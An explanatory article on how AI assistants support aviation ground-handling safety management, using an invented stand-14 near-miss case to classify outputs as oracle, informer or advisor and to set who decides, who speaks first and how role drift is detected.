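# AI Assistants in Operational Safety Management: Informer, Oracle and Advisor Roles, and Who Makes the Final Decision

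## Safety management and the place of an AI assistant in it

Operational safety management is the continuing work of finding hazards, judging risks, choosing controls and checking that those controls work while an operation runs. Airlines, railways and chemical plants do it. An AI assistant for this work gives staff information, warnings or recommendations but cannot carry out operational actions. People formally make the decisions, but much of the difficulty with such assistants is whether that remains true in practice on a busy shift.

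Aviation makes a good model for the rest, because its regulators have written the duties down in detail, including who must report to whom.

### What a safety management system does

An organisation does this work through a safety management system (SMS), its formal set of policies, duties and procedures. An SMS consists mainly of people with assigned tasks and the records they keep, though software may help to run it. *Safety Management System*, a guide by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), divides an SMS into four components. Under safety policy, senior managers set safety objectives and decide the methods and organisation for meeting them. In safety risk management, staff describe a piece of work, identify its hazards, analyse and assess the risk, and control it. Safety assurance uses audits, staff reports and operating data to check whether the controls still work. Safety promotion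 covers training and sharing lessons.

Risk management and assurance form a loop. Once managers accept a risk, routine monitoring takes over. If monitoring turns up a new hazard or a control that no longer works, the case goes back to the start of risk management.

Ground handling is the servicing of an aircraft between its arrival and its next departure. It employs over 300,000 people at EU airports, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2025), but had no EU safety regulation of its own until the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/20* (2024). The regulation applies from 27 March 2028 and requires each handling company it covers to run an SMS proportionate to its size and activities. Some handlers will therefore be writing their safety procedures in the same years that they first try out AI.

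### Four near misses at stand 14

In this invented example, a ground handling company at a European airport has a duty safety manager, who is responsible for safety during a shift. Staff have filed four near-miss reports in eleven days at stand 14, a parking position for aircraft. In each case, a baggage tractor was inside the equipment restraint area while an aircraft was still rolling in. The European Commission defines this area as a safety buffer around the aircraft that, during arrival, must stay clear of everything except the equipment and people needed for the manoeuvre. Nobody was hurt. Three of the four events happened in rain. The company has an AI assistant that can read the reports, weather data and procedures, but it cannot stop a tractor, change a roster or close a stand.

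The eCFR's *Part 5—Safety Management Systems*, the US rule on SMSs for airlines and aircraft manufacturers, defines a hazard as a condition or object that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an accident or incident. At stand 14, the hazard is traffic in a space that an arriving aircraft needs. A control is any means of reducing or removing a hazard's effects, such as a painted line behind which tractors must wait until the aircraft has stopped.

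OSHwiki, the encyclopaedia of the EU's workplace safety agency, defines a near miss as an unplanned event that could have caused injury, illness or damage but did not. Some researchers also count unsafe conditions in which nothing has happened yet, so two companies with identical working conditions can report different totals. Totals also tend to rise after a campaign for better reporting, when staff are more alert but the work is no more dangerous. Anyone interpreting an assistant's count of reports needs to know about both effects.

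Risk combines the predicted severity of a hazard's effect with its likelihood, and a risk rating puts the two on a scale. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Annex I (Part-ORGH)* (2025), written for ground handlers, reproduces the matrix of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for civil aviation:

| Likelihood | A: Catastrophic | B: Hazardous | C: Major | D: Minor | E: Negligible |
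|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Frequent | Intolerable | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 4: Occasional | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 3: Remote | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable |
| 2: Improbable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 1: Extremely improbable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

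Suppose the duty safety manager judges that a collision at stand 14 would be major and its likelihood occasional. The rating is 4C, which is tolerable, so work can continue with mitigation, though a manager may have to accept the risk. Raising the severity by one step would make the rating 4B, and raising the likelihood by one step would make it 5C. Both are intolerable, and the recommended response is to mitigate at once or stop the activity. The matrix has no formula for converting four reports in eleven days into "occasional" or "frequent", so an assistant that suggests either word, even in passing, comes close to recommending whether the stand stays in use.

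### Who decides and who answers

Front-line workers service the aircraft and report what goes wrong. Under the European Commission regulation, they can report confidentially, or anonymously if they prefer, and the company must not attribute blame. Supervisors make sure crews follow the procedures. The safety manager runs the SMS, helps others identify hazards and analyse risks, follows up on agreed measures and gives independent advice. The safety manager reports directly to the accountable executive, called the accountable manager in the European rules, who must have the power to allocate enough resources for safe work.

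"Duty safety manager" is the invented company's own title. The regulation lets a handler appoint people to manage safety at a particular airport, and they report to the safety manager of the whole organisation.

EASA's guidance lists a safety manager's duties, from monitoring and reporting to independent advice, but it does not include a right to stop work, which has to come from the company. A handler must define the decision-making and authority that go with each function, and EASA says it should specify which levels of management may judge a risk tolerable. The eCFR likewise requires US operators to identify the levels of management that may accept a safety risk. In the example, the company's manual lets the duty safety manager keep the company's own vehicles away from stand 14 for the rest of a shift, but the airport operator decides whether to close the stand to aircraft.

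Authority, responsibility and accountability are easy to confuse, but different people can hold them. Suppose the duty safety manager lets work continue, and that evening a tractor strikes an engine. The duty safety manager had authority, the recognised right to decide what would be done. The shift supervisor had responsibility for the assigned task of keeping tractors behind the line. The accountable manager has accountability, the duty to answer for the result, even if off duty at the time. In EASA's terms, a person can delegate or share responsibility, but not accountability. Even if the assistant had rated the risk as low, it would hold none of the three, because it has no right to decide anything and nobody can hold it to account.

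### What the assistant is, and what organisations use it for

An assistant that reads reports and replies in sentences uses a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can read and write ordinary language. An LLM uses statistics to predict which words are likely to follow the text so far, so its output can be fluent but wrong. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) lists incorrect, misleading and out-of-context output among the risks of using LLMs for safety work.

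Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common but partial remedy. The software searches a chosen set of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the LLM with the question, and the LLM answers from them. For a question about stand 14, the search could fetch the four reports and the current arrival procedure, whereas an LLM alone would draw on whatever its training text contained about airports in general. The manager can also check the answer against the passages. Errors still occur because the search can miss a report or return a superseded procedure, and the LLM can misread the right passage.

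After a forum of about 240 aviation professionals in Brussels, the Flight Safety Foundation reported that by mid-2026 AI was already supporting safety reporting, occurrence analysis, operational monitoring, prediction, training and decision support in aviation. Several of the uses it listed would fit stand 14. AI can prompt a worker filing a report for missing details and turn free-text narratives into data that analysts can search. It can pick out weak signals scattered across many reports, compare internal procedures with regulations to find gaps, and forecast the hours when workload will reduce safety margins, early enough for managers to add staff.

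It is unclear how widespread any of this is. The forum report is a discussion paper, many of the presentations came from organisations with substantial AI capability, and it contains no figures on accidents or injuries avoided. Adoption has advanced, however. *Exploring the Role of Generative AI in Occupational Environment, Health and Safety*, Evemy's review of 27 publications from 2018 to 2024 for the National Safety Council, a US non-profit, found mostly concepts and pilot tests. *The Role of Safety Management Systems* (Ziakkas, Bokas and Henneberry, 2026) names Turkish Airlines, the Lufthansa Group and Sky Express as operators that have planned and begun to bring AI analytics into their SMS. Bokas works at Sky Express, and the paper offers these cases as illustrations, without measurements.

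An AI assistant can help people carry out the risk management and assurance in an SMS, but it is also a change that the SMS has to assess. Under the European Commission regulation, a handler must assess the safety risks of any change to its processes that directly affects its ability to work safely. It must also assess the risks from hazards that come with bought-in products. For software whose malfunction would endanger a flight, EASA recommends testing before first use and again after updates. An assistant that only reads and writes text may fall outside that last group, but it should go through the same tests because its advice can still change what crews do around an aircraft.

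### Where the assistant stops

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a model of automation that splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A machine can take over a little or a lot of each stage. At stand 14, acquiring information means gathering the reports and the weather data, and analysing it means noticing that three of the four events happened in rain. Deciding would include proposing that tractors wait further back in wet weather, and acting would be making the radio call that holds them there.

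An assistant can contribute to every stage up to and including the decision, but it does not carry the decision out. For the deciding stage, the same three researchers used a ten-level scale. At the fourth level the computer suggests one option, and at the fifth it carries out that suggestion if a person approves. An assistant never goes beyond the fourth level, because even after the duty safety manager agrees with its suggestion, a person has to pick up the radio.

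The stage of a task at which a machine helps affects the people who work with it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a US expert committee, draws on experiments that varied which stages of a simulated task the automation handled. It found that AI that improves people's understanding of events is the most useful and the least likely to leave them "out of the loop", too poorly informed about the situation to step in when the machine fails. Recommendations can help if people can easily see the basis for them, but they may also bias the decision. AI that completes a whole function, from gathering data to acting, is the riskiest. The committee cites the "lumberjack effect": more automation improves results while it works but can make the consequences worse when it fails.

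Some researchers reject such scales because they treat people and machines as interchangeable parts with a fixed division of labour. Defenders answer that the level can change from one moment to the next, and that "semi-autonomous" has no clear meaning without a scale. The scale is useful for marking where an assistant's output ends, but it does not determine whether the assistant should wait for questions as an oracle, report facts and warnings unasked as an informer, or recommend measures as an advisor.

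It also does not show how much a person relies on the output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. The duty safety manager would show this bias by copying the assistant's "occasional" into the risk register without opening the reports, or by taking the absence of a warning on the twelfth day to mean that no fifth report has come in. In both cases the assistant took no action itself, as designed, but its output or silence still determined the decision. The Flight Safety Foundation warns that over-reliance can also erode expertise and the ability to challenge AI output. It recommends mandatory human review before any AI finding triggers a safety action, but such a review protects only to the extent that the reviewer examines the evidence.

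### Tool or teammate

People in the field disagree about what to call such a system. The Flight Safety Foundation wants staff to regard AI as a decision-support tool and advises against calling it a "teammate". Its best reason is that people who think of a model as a colleague credit it with abilities it lacks and then misjudge how it will behave. For example, a human colleague who had seen a fifth report would probably mention it, but an assistant might do so only if someone had set it up to.

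Ziakkas and colleagues point out that AI systems now take part in diagnosis, prioritisation and recommendation, which used to be human work. Risk therefore arises increasingly from how people and systems interact, and less from the failure of a single component. The National Academies likewise treat people and automation that depend on each other for a common goal as a team whose joint performance researchers can study. So a company that tests its assistant alone may learn that nine in ten of its answers are right, but not whether the duty safety manager notices the wrong ones.

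The two sides disagree less than their wording suggests, since Ziakkas and colleagues also want authority and responsibility to stay with people. But they recommend that training emphasise "shared responsibility between humans and AI systems", and the Foundation's worry about this seems justified, because no person carries whatever share falls to the assistant. "Tool" is the safer word in any document that assigns duties. The case for studying person and assistant together holds whichever word a company prefers.

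## Classifying the assistant's role

An assistant can play several roles in one morning. At nine, the duty safety manager asks it for the arrival procedure. At eleven, it sends the manager an unrequested notice of a new near-miss report, and at noon it proposes holding tractors further back. One label for the whole product would hide these differences, so it is better to classify each output separately. The company still decides which role the product should play, and can use the classified outputs to check whether it does.

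### Three questions for any output

1. Who started the exchange, a person or the assistant?
2. Does the output state facts, or does it recommend something?
3. Who may settle the matter?

The answers to the first two questions give the role:

| | The output states facts | The output recommends |
|---|---|---|
| A person asked | Oracle | Advisor |
| Nobody asked | Informer | Advisor |

An oracle answers only when a person asks. An informer reports a fact or a warning without being asked, but does not say what to do about it. An advisor recommends a judgement or a course of action, whether or not anyone has asked. Both kinds of recommendation count as advice because the person who receives them must either accept the proposal or find grounds for rejecting it.

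Initiative here means who starts an exchange or moves it on, but the term has several definitions. Jiang and Arkin (2015), writing about human-robot teams, quote a dictionary definition, the power to "take charge before others do", and list narrower meanings from research on conversational software, such as taking control of a conversation by presenting a goal. To sort messages, it is enough to ask whether a person asked for the output at that moment. Suppose the duty safety manager types on Monday, "Tell me whenever a report mentions stand 14", and a notice arrives on Thursday. The notice counts as unasked because the manager chose the topic but not the moment, and may be busy with something else. One message can also contain two roles. If the manager asks for the arrival procedure and the answer ends with news of a fifth near miss, the procedure is an oracle's output and the news is an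 informer's.

An assistant's output is a recommendation, rather than a fact, if someone could disobey it. A supervisor can disobey "keep the tractors back until the rain stops", whereas "three of the four events happened in rain" is simply true or false. A forecast such as "rain is likely at 16:00" counts as a fact for this purpose, even though it is uncertain. A risk rating counts as a recommendation because it is a judgement to which the risk matrix attaches a response. A manager who receives "5C" has in effect received "mitigate at once or stop". An output is likewise a recommendation if a company rule, a colour code or a settled habit ties an action to it.

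A selection of facts can still steer the reader. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) had an LLM explain opposite verdicts on the same lung scan report. The LLM cited the same small defect in an artery both times, once as a sign of a blood clot and once as possibly too slight for a diagnosis. At stand 14, a list of reports that left out the one dry-weather event would contain only facts but still favour a measure against rain. Anyone classifying an output should therefore check what it omits.

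The assistant's role does not determine who makes the final decision. "Close stand 14 until the line is repainted" is a recommendation whoever reads it, but the decision belongs to the airport operator, not to the duty safety manager. If the company adopts a rule that its vehicles must avoid any stand with a red risk score until the accountable manager lifts the restriction, the duty safety manager can no longer decide whether vehicles may use that stand, even though the score is presented as before.

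In experiments too, the way work passes between team members does not determine who leads. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) coded the two separately in 54 studies of human-AI teams. Where members took turns, one of them usually led throughout, but they shared the leadership in a quiz study and rotated it in a study of the card game Hanabi. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes how an AI could join a team's discussion of how to divide its tasks while people keep the final decision.

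### Six messages from stand 14

| Message | Who started | Content | Role | Who may settle the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, a list of the four near-miss reports | Person | Facts | Oracle | Duty safety manager |
| An unrequested notice that a fifth report has arrived | Assistant | Facts | Informer | Duty safety manager |
| An unrequested proposal to hold tractors ten metres further back in rain | Assistant | Recommendation | Advisor | Duty safety manager |
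| "Yes, until the line is repainted", in reply to "should we close the stand?" | Person | Recommendation | Advisor | Airport operator |
| A dashboard tile that turns red for stand 14, without text | Assistant | Unstated recommendation | Advisor | The manager whom the manual authorises to judge the risk tolerable |
| A requested summary of the reports that adds "likelihood: occasional" | Person | Facts and a recommended rating | Oracle for the summary, advisor for the rating | The manager whom the manual authorises to rate the risk |

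A system that answers "yes" to the question about closing the stand is giving advice, which takes it out of the oracle role even if the design documents call it an oracle. A company that wants an oracle can have the software reply that four near misses are on file, that three of them happened in rain, that the manual sets no number of near misses at which a stand must close, and that closure is up to the airport operator. That reply gives the manager information for a decision without proposing one.

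The red tile does more than summarise data, although a developer might disagree. A manager who lets traffic continue at a red stand will have to explain why, but would not have to explain ignoring a neutral fact. A plain count of reports, with no colour or threshold, would keep the tile within the informer role.

The summary is the easiest to misclassify because the manager asked for facts and most of the text is factual. But its final word places the risk on the matrix, which affects whether work at the stand may continue. A reviewer who classified the summary as a whole would miss the part that most influences the decision.

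### Where the names come from

Oracle, informer and advisor are working terms, not standard ones. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed method for categorising the roles of AI. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, uses two basic roles, implementer and coordinator, but neither fits software that only informs and advises.

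Of the three roles, "advisor" has the closest match in research. Hughes and Habli take the task type "advising others" from the psychology of teams, where it means giving professional support without authority over the person who receives it. In writing on AI safety, "oracle" also means a powerful AI that its makers confine to answering questions. "Informer" can also mean someone who reports on colleagues, so a company that depends on blame-free reporting may want to use another name for the role with staff.

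### What other schemes add

Bach and colleagues sorted 24 systems by how much decision-making authority the AI had. In 16, the AI assisted a person who made the decision. In four, the person and the AI had roughly equal authority, for instance over how to drive a car. Two were tools under human control, and two were social robots meant to respond to people's emotions. The assistant at stand 14 would belong with the 16 in any of its three roles, so this scheme cannot replace the first two questions. The reviewers suspect that roles lie on a scale from full human control to full AI control, and that one system can have different roles in different applications. Their evidence comes mostly from healthcare, and none of the 24 systems had reached proven use in daily operations.

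European aviation has a scale of its own, which *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) summarises from EASA's guidance:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1A | Supports people with machine learning |
| 1B | Serves as a cognitive assistant |
| 2A | Completes tasks when the operator demands it |
| 2B | Takes initiative, carries out tasks and can negotiate with people |
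| 3A | Runs the operation while a person oversees it and can intervene |
| 3B | Runs the operation with no possibility of human intervention |

An assistant that cannot act on the operation fits level 1 best, whether it answers, warns or recommends. The scale is more useful for recognising when a product is no longer an assistant than for distinguishing these roles. If a vendor's update let the software at stand 14 change a roster on request, the software would move to level 2A and need a different safety assessment.

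A higher level does not always mean less human authority. The same paper describes two research prototypes that both leave the pilots in charge. One directs a startled pilot to the relevant instruments and is classified as level 1B. The other works with the crew to choose a new destination when weather closes an airport, and is classified as level 2B because it negotiates with them.

Hughes and Habli also urge caution about the evidence. The largest of their five clusters, with 18 studies (34%), consists of one AI assisting one person. The two take turns doing separate parts of the task, and only the person may make the final decision. This arrangement resembles that of the duty safety manager and the assistant, but the most common task was classifying objects such as pictures of dogs, and in 15 of the 18 studies the AI gave advice, so findings about "AI assistants" from this cluster are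 mostly findings about advisors. The cluster also combines studies in which the person answers before seeing the AI's output with studies in which the person sees the output first, and this order has its own effects. The search covered only papers that use the term "human-AI team", so it missed research on alarms and warnings published under other names.

None of the 54 studies had a leader from outside the team. The person who can close stand 14 works for another organisation and may never see the assistant's output. The duty safety manager then has to relay the case for closure, and experiments in which the AI's user also makes the decision cannot show how much of the evidence would reach that person.

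The most detailed scheme comes from Chappidi and colleagues, who found 17 recurring patterns, or "archetypes", in 113 papers on decisions made with LLMs. Several archetypes divide the advisor role more finely. A "second opinion" offers another view of a case, a "counterargument" argues for the next best option, and a "judge" rates an existing answer. A "knowledge checker", which supplies or confirms facts, is close to an oracle. The informer has no obvious counterpart on the list. Forty-eight of the papers combined at least two archetypes, which is another reason to classify outputs rather than products.

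Chappidi and colleagues then tested whether the archetype changes what an LLM answers. They took 100 radiology reports on patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), half of whom had one. They had first excluded every report that mentioned embolism by name, to keep the cases difficult. They gave each report to GPT-4o, now an old model, with a different prompt for each archetype. Accuracy ranged from 87% to 95%, and the verdicts differed between archetypes by more than chance would explain.

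Both extremes came from the "judge" prompts, which asked GPT-4o to check another AI's verdict. It was right in 95% of cases when that verdict was "clot" and in 87% when the verdict was "no clot". As a second opinion, it found 45 of the 50 clots when told that a doctor had seen one, but only 40 when told that the doctor had seen none. In six of the 100 cases, it agreed with the doctor whichever finding it was given.

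The test used one model and one set of prompts, and no doctor worked with the answers, so the percentages will not apply to an airport. The direction of the effect is still a reason for caution. A company that tests its assistant with neutral questions cannot assume the same accuracy when a duty safety manager writes, "I'd call this remote, do you agree?" Its tests should include questions that contain an opinion, and some of those opinions should be wrong.

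### How roles drift

Role drift occurs when an assistant's role changes in practice without anyone deciding to change it. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026), a framework for managers, treats such movement as normal because real arrangements often fall between its five typical positions, combine them or move among them.

A review by Bach and colleagues describes a map of a model's predictions that developers built so users could assess how well the model performed. Pathologists began using the map to help diagnose patients, by finding areas worth a closer look and double-checking a possible diagnosis. The review also mentions a blood transfusion calculator that clinicians could use on patients outside the group it was meant for.

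At stand 14, the assistant's role could drift as staff ask different kinds of questions. They might first ask for records, then whether four near misses is a lot, and then whether they should hold the tractors. An LLM will probably answer all three unless the company has set limits. The role could also drift through an update that adds an unrequested "suggested next step" under each answer. Even if the output stays the same, staff could change how they use it. If supervisors start clearing the stand every time they receive notice of a new report, they are treating the notice as an instruction, although its wording still fits the informer role.

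People can also change an assistant's role deliberately. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais, 2026) reports interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies about whether they treated LLMs as tools or teammates. Teams moved a system towards the tool role by narrowing its tasks, adding reviews or rearranging the work so that people visibly stayed in control. When they could not make the role clear, they often dropped the system even though they expected it to perform well. One engineer recalled, "The breakthrough wasn't making the model better. It was making the role clearer." The study covered software teams rather than safety departments, but a handler has the same options.

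### Finding drift in the logs

A useful log records the time, any question the person asked, the full output and the software version. Some drift will show in these entries alone, as more questions contain "should we" or "is it safe", more answers contain instructions or ratings, and more messages arrive unasked. Suppose the company approved the assistant as an oracle in January, when 3 of 100 sampled answers contained a recommendation. If 30 of 100 do so in June, the assistant is working as an advisor in almost a third of its answers. Two people should classify the sample separately, because they may disagree about cases like the red tile.

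A change in how staff use the output will not appear there, so someone has to compare the log with the risk register and the shift records to find it. Signs of drift include entries that repeat the assistant's wording, decisions made within seconds of an output, and source reports that nobody opened. None of these proves drift, because a manager may accept a suggestion quickly when it is plainly right. The signs are based on the definitions rather than field studies, so a company should use them to choose which cases to discuss with staff.

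The company should repeat the classification after any change to the model, its instructions, its documents or its screen layout, when a new group of staff starts using the assistant, and after any incident in which an output played a part. It should also do so when company rules change, since a new rule can turn a score into a recommendation with no change to the software. If the role has changed, the company can restrict the assistant to its approved role or approve the new one and add the controls it needs. Either way, the change should go through the SMS like any other.

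### Choosing a role

*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) proposes assigning AI roles by the risk and complexity of the task. This also makes sense for a safety assistant, since one company may need different roles for different tasks.

Time is often the main constraint on which role the assistant can play. A supervisor with an aircraft rolling in will not type a question, so only an informer or an unprompted advisor can help, and only with a very short message. An oracle suits work such as a weekly review of reports, when the duty safety manager has time to read the sources. An advisor's finished proposal seems attractive under pressure, and Bach and colleagues warn that people in a fast, overwhelming workplace may follow a recommendation over their own training, especially if the system shows high confidence. In a driving study in their review, however,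 people relied on the AI less when the risk was high.

If missing a hazard would be worse than a false alarm, an informer has an advantage over an oracle, which responds only when asked. If a wrong measure could itself do harm, for example by sending aircraft to a more crowded part of the airport, it is safer for the assistant to provide facts than a recommendation that may bias the decision. A second opinion may be a weak safeguard against something the manager has missed. In the radiology test, GPT-4o missed more clots when the prompt stated that a doctor had found none, which is when a second opinion matters most.

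Expertise affects both what staff need and what they can check. An oracle works well for people who know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. A new duty safety manager might not think to ask about the weather, so an informer that alerts them to rain is more helpful. An advisor could help a newcomer even more, but newcomers are also less able to spot a bad recommendation, so an experienced colleague should receive the recommendations too until the newcomer can judge them.

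For stand 14, this favours an oracle for procedures and an informer for new reports and approaching rain, because staff cannot ask about a report they do not know exists. Recommended ratings and measures fit best in the weekly review, when the duty safety manager has time to open the reports and disagree with the recommendations.

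## Deciding who speaks first and when

Once the company has chosen a role for each task, it still has to decide whether the assistant or the person gives a judgment first. If it doesn't, the order will be whichever one the vendor built in. An advisor can show the duty safety manager a risk rating before the manager has opened the reports, or after the manager has written down a rating. The text on the screen may be the same either way, but in the first case the manager is checking the advisor's rating, and in the second the manager is comparing it with their own.

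### Seven patterns of exchange

Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, reviewed the orders in which researchers have had people and AI act. They selected 105 user studies of AI-assisted decisions from 3,770 search results and broke each one into steps. The person or the AI may "predict" by answering the main problem alone, or "decide" by settling the final answer after considering any help. Either may also "provide" answers to a side question, "display" supporting evidence, "request" something, "collect" inputs the other needs, "modify" the other's output or "delegate" the decision. They labeled any remaining steps "other".

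Some studies tested more than one order, so the 105 studies contained 131 sequences of steps. Seven patterns recurred:

| Pattern | Order of steps | Example from the studies | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first | The person sees the problem and the AI's answer together, then decides | Judging whether a student will pass, with the AI's prediction beside the student's data | 67 |
| AI-follow | The person answers, sees the AI's answer, then decides | Predicting the outcome of speed dates, then predicting again | 28 |
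| Request-driven | The person asks the AI for an answer or for evidence | Asking an AI to find a house that meets certain requirements | 25 |
| Secondary assistance | The AI gives related information but does not answer the main problem | Weighing an AI's risk score in an investment decision | 16 |
| User-guided adjustment | The person changes the AI's inputs or corrects its output | Altering the details of a case to see how a prediction of reoffending changes | 9 |
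| Delegation | One side hands the decision to the other | Giving an AI part of a fund to invest | 9 |
| AI-guided dialogue | The AI asks for information step by step, then answers | Identifying a bird one feature at a time | 6 |

The counts add up to more than 131 because one sequence can combine several patterns. Safety staff would call the "AI-follow" order human-first.

Simple exchanges were the most common. In about half the sequences, the AI's answer was on the screen from the start, and the person accepted or rejected it. The request-driven pattern gave people less control than its name suggests, because the request was optional in only three of the 14 sequences where the person could ask for the AI's answer.

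These counts show what researchers chose to study, which is a poor guide to what works. AI-first makes it easy to show that an AI changes decisions, and AI-follow is popular because it separates the AI's influence from the person's own judgement. More than half of the tasks used non-experts, and 39 of the 105 studies simulated the AI. The search ended in June 2023, so the review largely predates research on LLM assistants.

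Both common orders have a known weakness. AI-first risks anchoring, in which the first figure a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it. AI-follow lets the person think first, but Gomez and colleagues cite a study of clinical imaging in which participants rarely revised their provisional diagnosis when the AI disagreed. A company that chooses AI-follow therefore also needs a rule that makes the manager respond to a disagreement, or the AI's opinion will come too late to affect the decision.

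An assistant that may only inform and advise must not be delegated decisions, but it can still end up making them when it sorts reports. If it passes some near-miss reports to the duty safety manager and files the rest as routine, it has decided which hazards the manager will consider.

### Turns, commentary and triggers

In most of these patterns, the person and the AI take turns. *Human-AI Interaction* (van Berkel, Skov and Kjeldskov, 2021) describes three kinds of interaction, only one of which is based on turn-taking.

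Intermittent interaction is a dialogue in which the person gives an explicit cue, the system responds, and nothing more happens until the next cue. The manager's typed question about the arrival procedure is an example.

In continuous interaction, the system monitors input continuously and comments when it detects something relevant. Van Berkel and different colleagues studied software that marks possible polyps on live video during a colonoscopy. The doctor keeps moving the endoscope and may ignore the marks. At stand 14, the assistant could follow a risk assessment as the manager types it and underline any likelihood given without citing a report.

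Proactive interaction begins when conditions match a preset rule. The usual examples are systems that act, such as lights that switch on when a person comes home. A safety assistant can use the same kind of trigger, but it has to send a message instead of acting.

People tend to carry expectations from the first kind into the other two. According to van Berkel and colleagues, users have traditionally learned that they start an exchange and the machine replies. A manager used to this may not realise that the assistant is also monitoring new reports, or may assume that it monitors everything when it covers only one stand. The screen should show what the assistant is monitoring and when it last checked.

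### What the two sides may share

An arrangement in which either side may start or steer the exchange has mixed initiative. Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of essays from 1999, present it as a flexible strategy in which person and computer each contribute what they do best at the most suitable time. In the most general case, James Allen wrote in a passage that Jiang and Arkin quote, the two sides' roles are "opportunistically negotiated" during the work. Allen also described more limited forms. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) lists his four levels, which would look like this at stand 14:

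1. Unsolicited reporting: the assistant sends news of a fifth near miss.
2. Subdialogue initiation: the assistant opens a short side exchange, for instance to ask which of two stands the manager means.
3. Fixed subtask initiation: the assistant leads on a defined piece of work, such as asking a driver for the details missing from a report, and then returns the lead.
4. Negotiated mixed initiative: the manager and the assistant work out who leads as they go.

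A safety assistant should stop at the third level. If somebody missed a hazard at the fourth, an investigator could not tell from the manual who was supposed to be leading. Negotiation would not reduce the company's rule-writing either, because designers still have to set its conditions in advance, as Holter and El-Assady (2024) point out in *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration*.

In *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (1997), Chu-Carroll and Brown distinguish dialogue initiative, which is leading the conversation, from task initiative, which is leading the work. In their example, a student who wants to take a course asks who teaches it. An adviser who gives only the name takes neither initiative. One who adds that the student lacks a prerequisite takes the dialogue initiative, because the conversation now turns to that problem. An adviser who then proposes a different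 course takes the task initiative as well.

Often one party leads the conversation while the other leads the task. Chu-Carroll and Brown labelled 1,042 turns in planning dialogues between a "manager" and a "system". In 26% of the turns, the system led the conversation while the manager led the task. The system led the task in only about 4%. The distinction is hard to apply consistently, however, and their coders agreed less reliably about who led the task than about who led the conversation.

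Of the three roles, only the advisor takes the task initiative. If the manager asks when the next aircraft is due at stand 14, the assistant can add that the restriction on tractors ends at 16:00 without giving advice. Telling the manager to extend the restriction would be advice. Saarland University's *1.4.7 Mixed initiative* describes a similar division for dialogue systems, in which the person keeps the initiative on the higher goals and the system handles details but may point out that a goal needs to change.

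For stand 14, either the manager or the assistant may raise a topic and choose when to speak, but the assistant needs a written reason to interrupt. The assistant may lead on small tasks listed in the manual, while the manager sets the aim of the work. Final decision authority and the duty to record the decision cannot be shared.

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) focuses mostly on timing and describes LookOut, a prototype that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated how likely the user was to want help, then stayed silent, asked or went ahead, depending on the expected benefit and harm. Asking was the middle option because an unneeded question does less harm than an unneeded action.

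Horvitz also measured how long people read an email before they called up the calendar. They took longer over longer messages, up to a limit. If a recommendation appears as soon as a near-miss report opens, it reaches the manager before they have read the report. Even where the company does not require a written first judgement, it can delay the recommendation by roughly the time the report takes to read.

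### Drawing who works and who watches

Team design patterns, a simple drawing method, show what each side does between turns, which a list of turns leaves out. *Teaming up with information agents* (van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht, 2021) uses a version in which a solid head stands for someone whose work directly advances the task, and a dotted head for someone doing indirect work such as monitoring. "Supervisory control" shows a machine doing the task while a person watches it. "Phased autonomy" shows a person who first does the task by hand, then passes it to the machine in a separate handover phase. Afterwards, the person still gives some attention to monitoring in case they have to take the task back.

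At stand 14 the work mostly passes the other way, from the assistant to the manager:

| Phase | Duty safety manager | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Does other work and checks now and then that the assistant is running | Reads incoming reports and weather data |
| Handover | Opens the notice and takes up the case | Presents the new report and its source |
| Assessment | Rates the risk and chooses a measure | Answers questions and watches for further reports |
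| Closing | Records the decision | Returns to watching |

The handover row is easy to leave out of a plan, but handovers take time. If the manager needs three minutes to stop other work and understand a notice, a warning two minutes before an aircraft arrives is too late. The watching row also includes a task for the manager that is probably not in any job description. Van Diggelen and colleagues had built a tool for trying out such patterns in intelligence analysis but had not yet compared them, so the drawings are an untested planning aid.

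### A human-first protocol for rating the risk

Suppose a fifth near-miss report comes in, no aircraft is due for two hours, and the manual authorises the duty safety manager to rate the risk. The manager has time to judge first.

| Step | Who acts | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant | Sends notice of the fifth report with a link to it | Facts only |
| 2 | Manager | Reads all five reports and asks for other records | The assistant answers with facts and shows no rating |
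| 3 | Manager | Enters a provisional severity and likelihood, with a reason | Commitment point: nobody can overwrite this entry |
| 4 | Assistant | Shows its own rating, the reports behind it and any evidence the manager's reason left out | First point at which it may recommend |
| 5 | Manager | Explains any difference in a sentence, then keeps or changes the rating | Both first ratings stay on file |
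| 6 | Manager | Records the final rating, the measure, who will carry it out and a review date | The exchange must end here, before the shift does |

During steps 2 and 3, the assistant may interrupt only to pass on a new report about the stand or a change that affects an incoming aircraft. These messages must contain only facts, because a judgement such as "this now looks frequent" would break the speaking order. From step 4 onward, the assistant may also interrupt to correct its own output.

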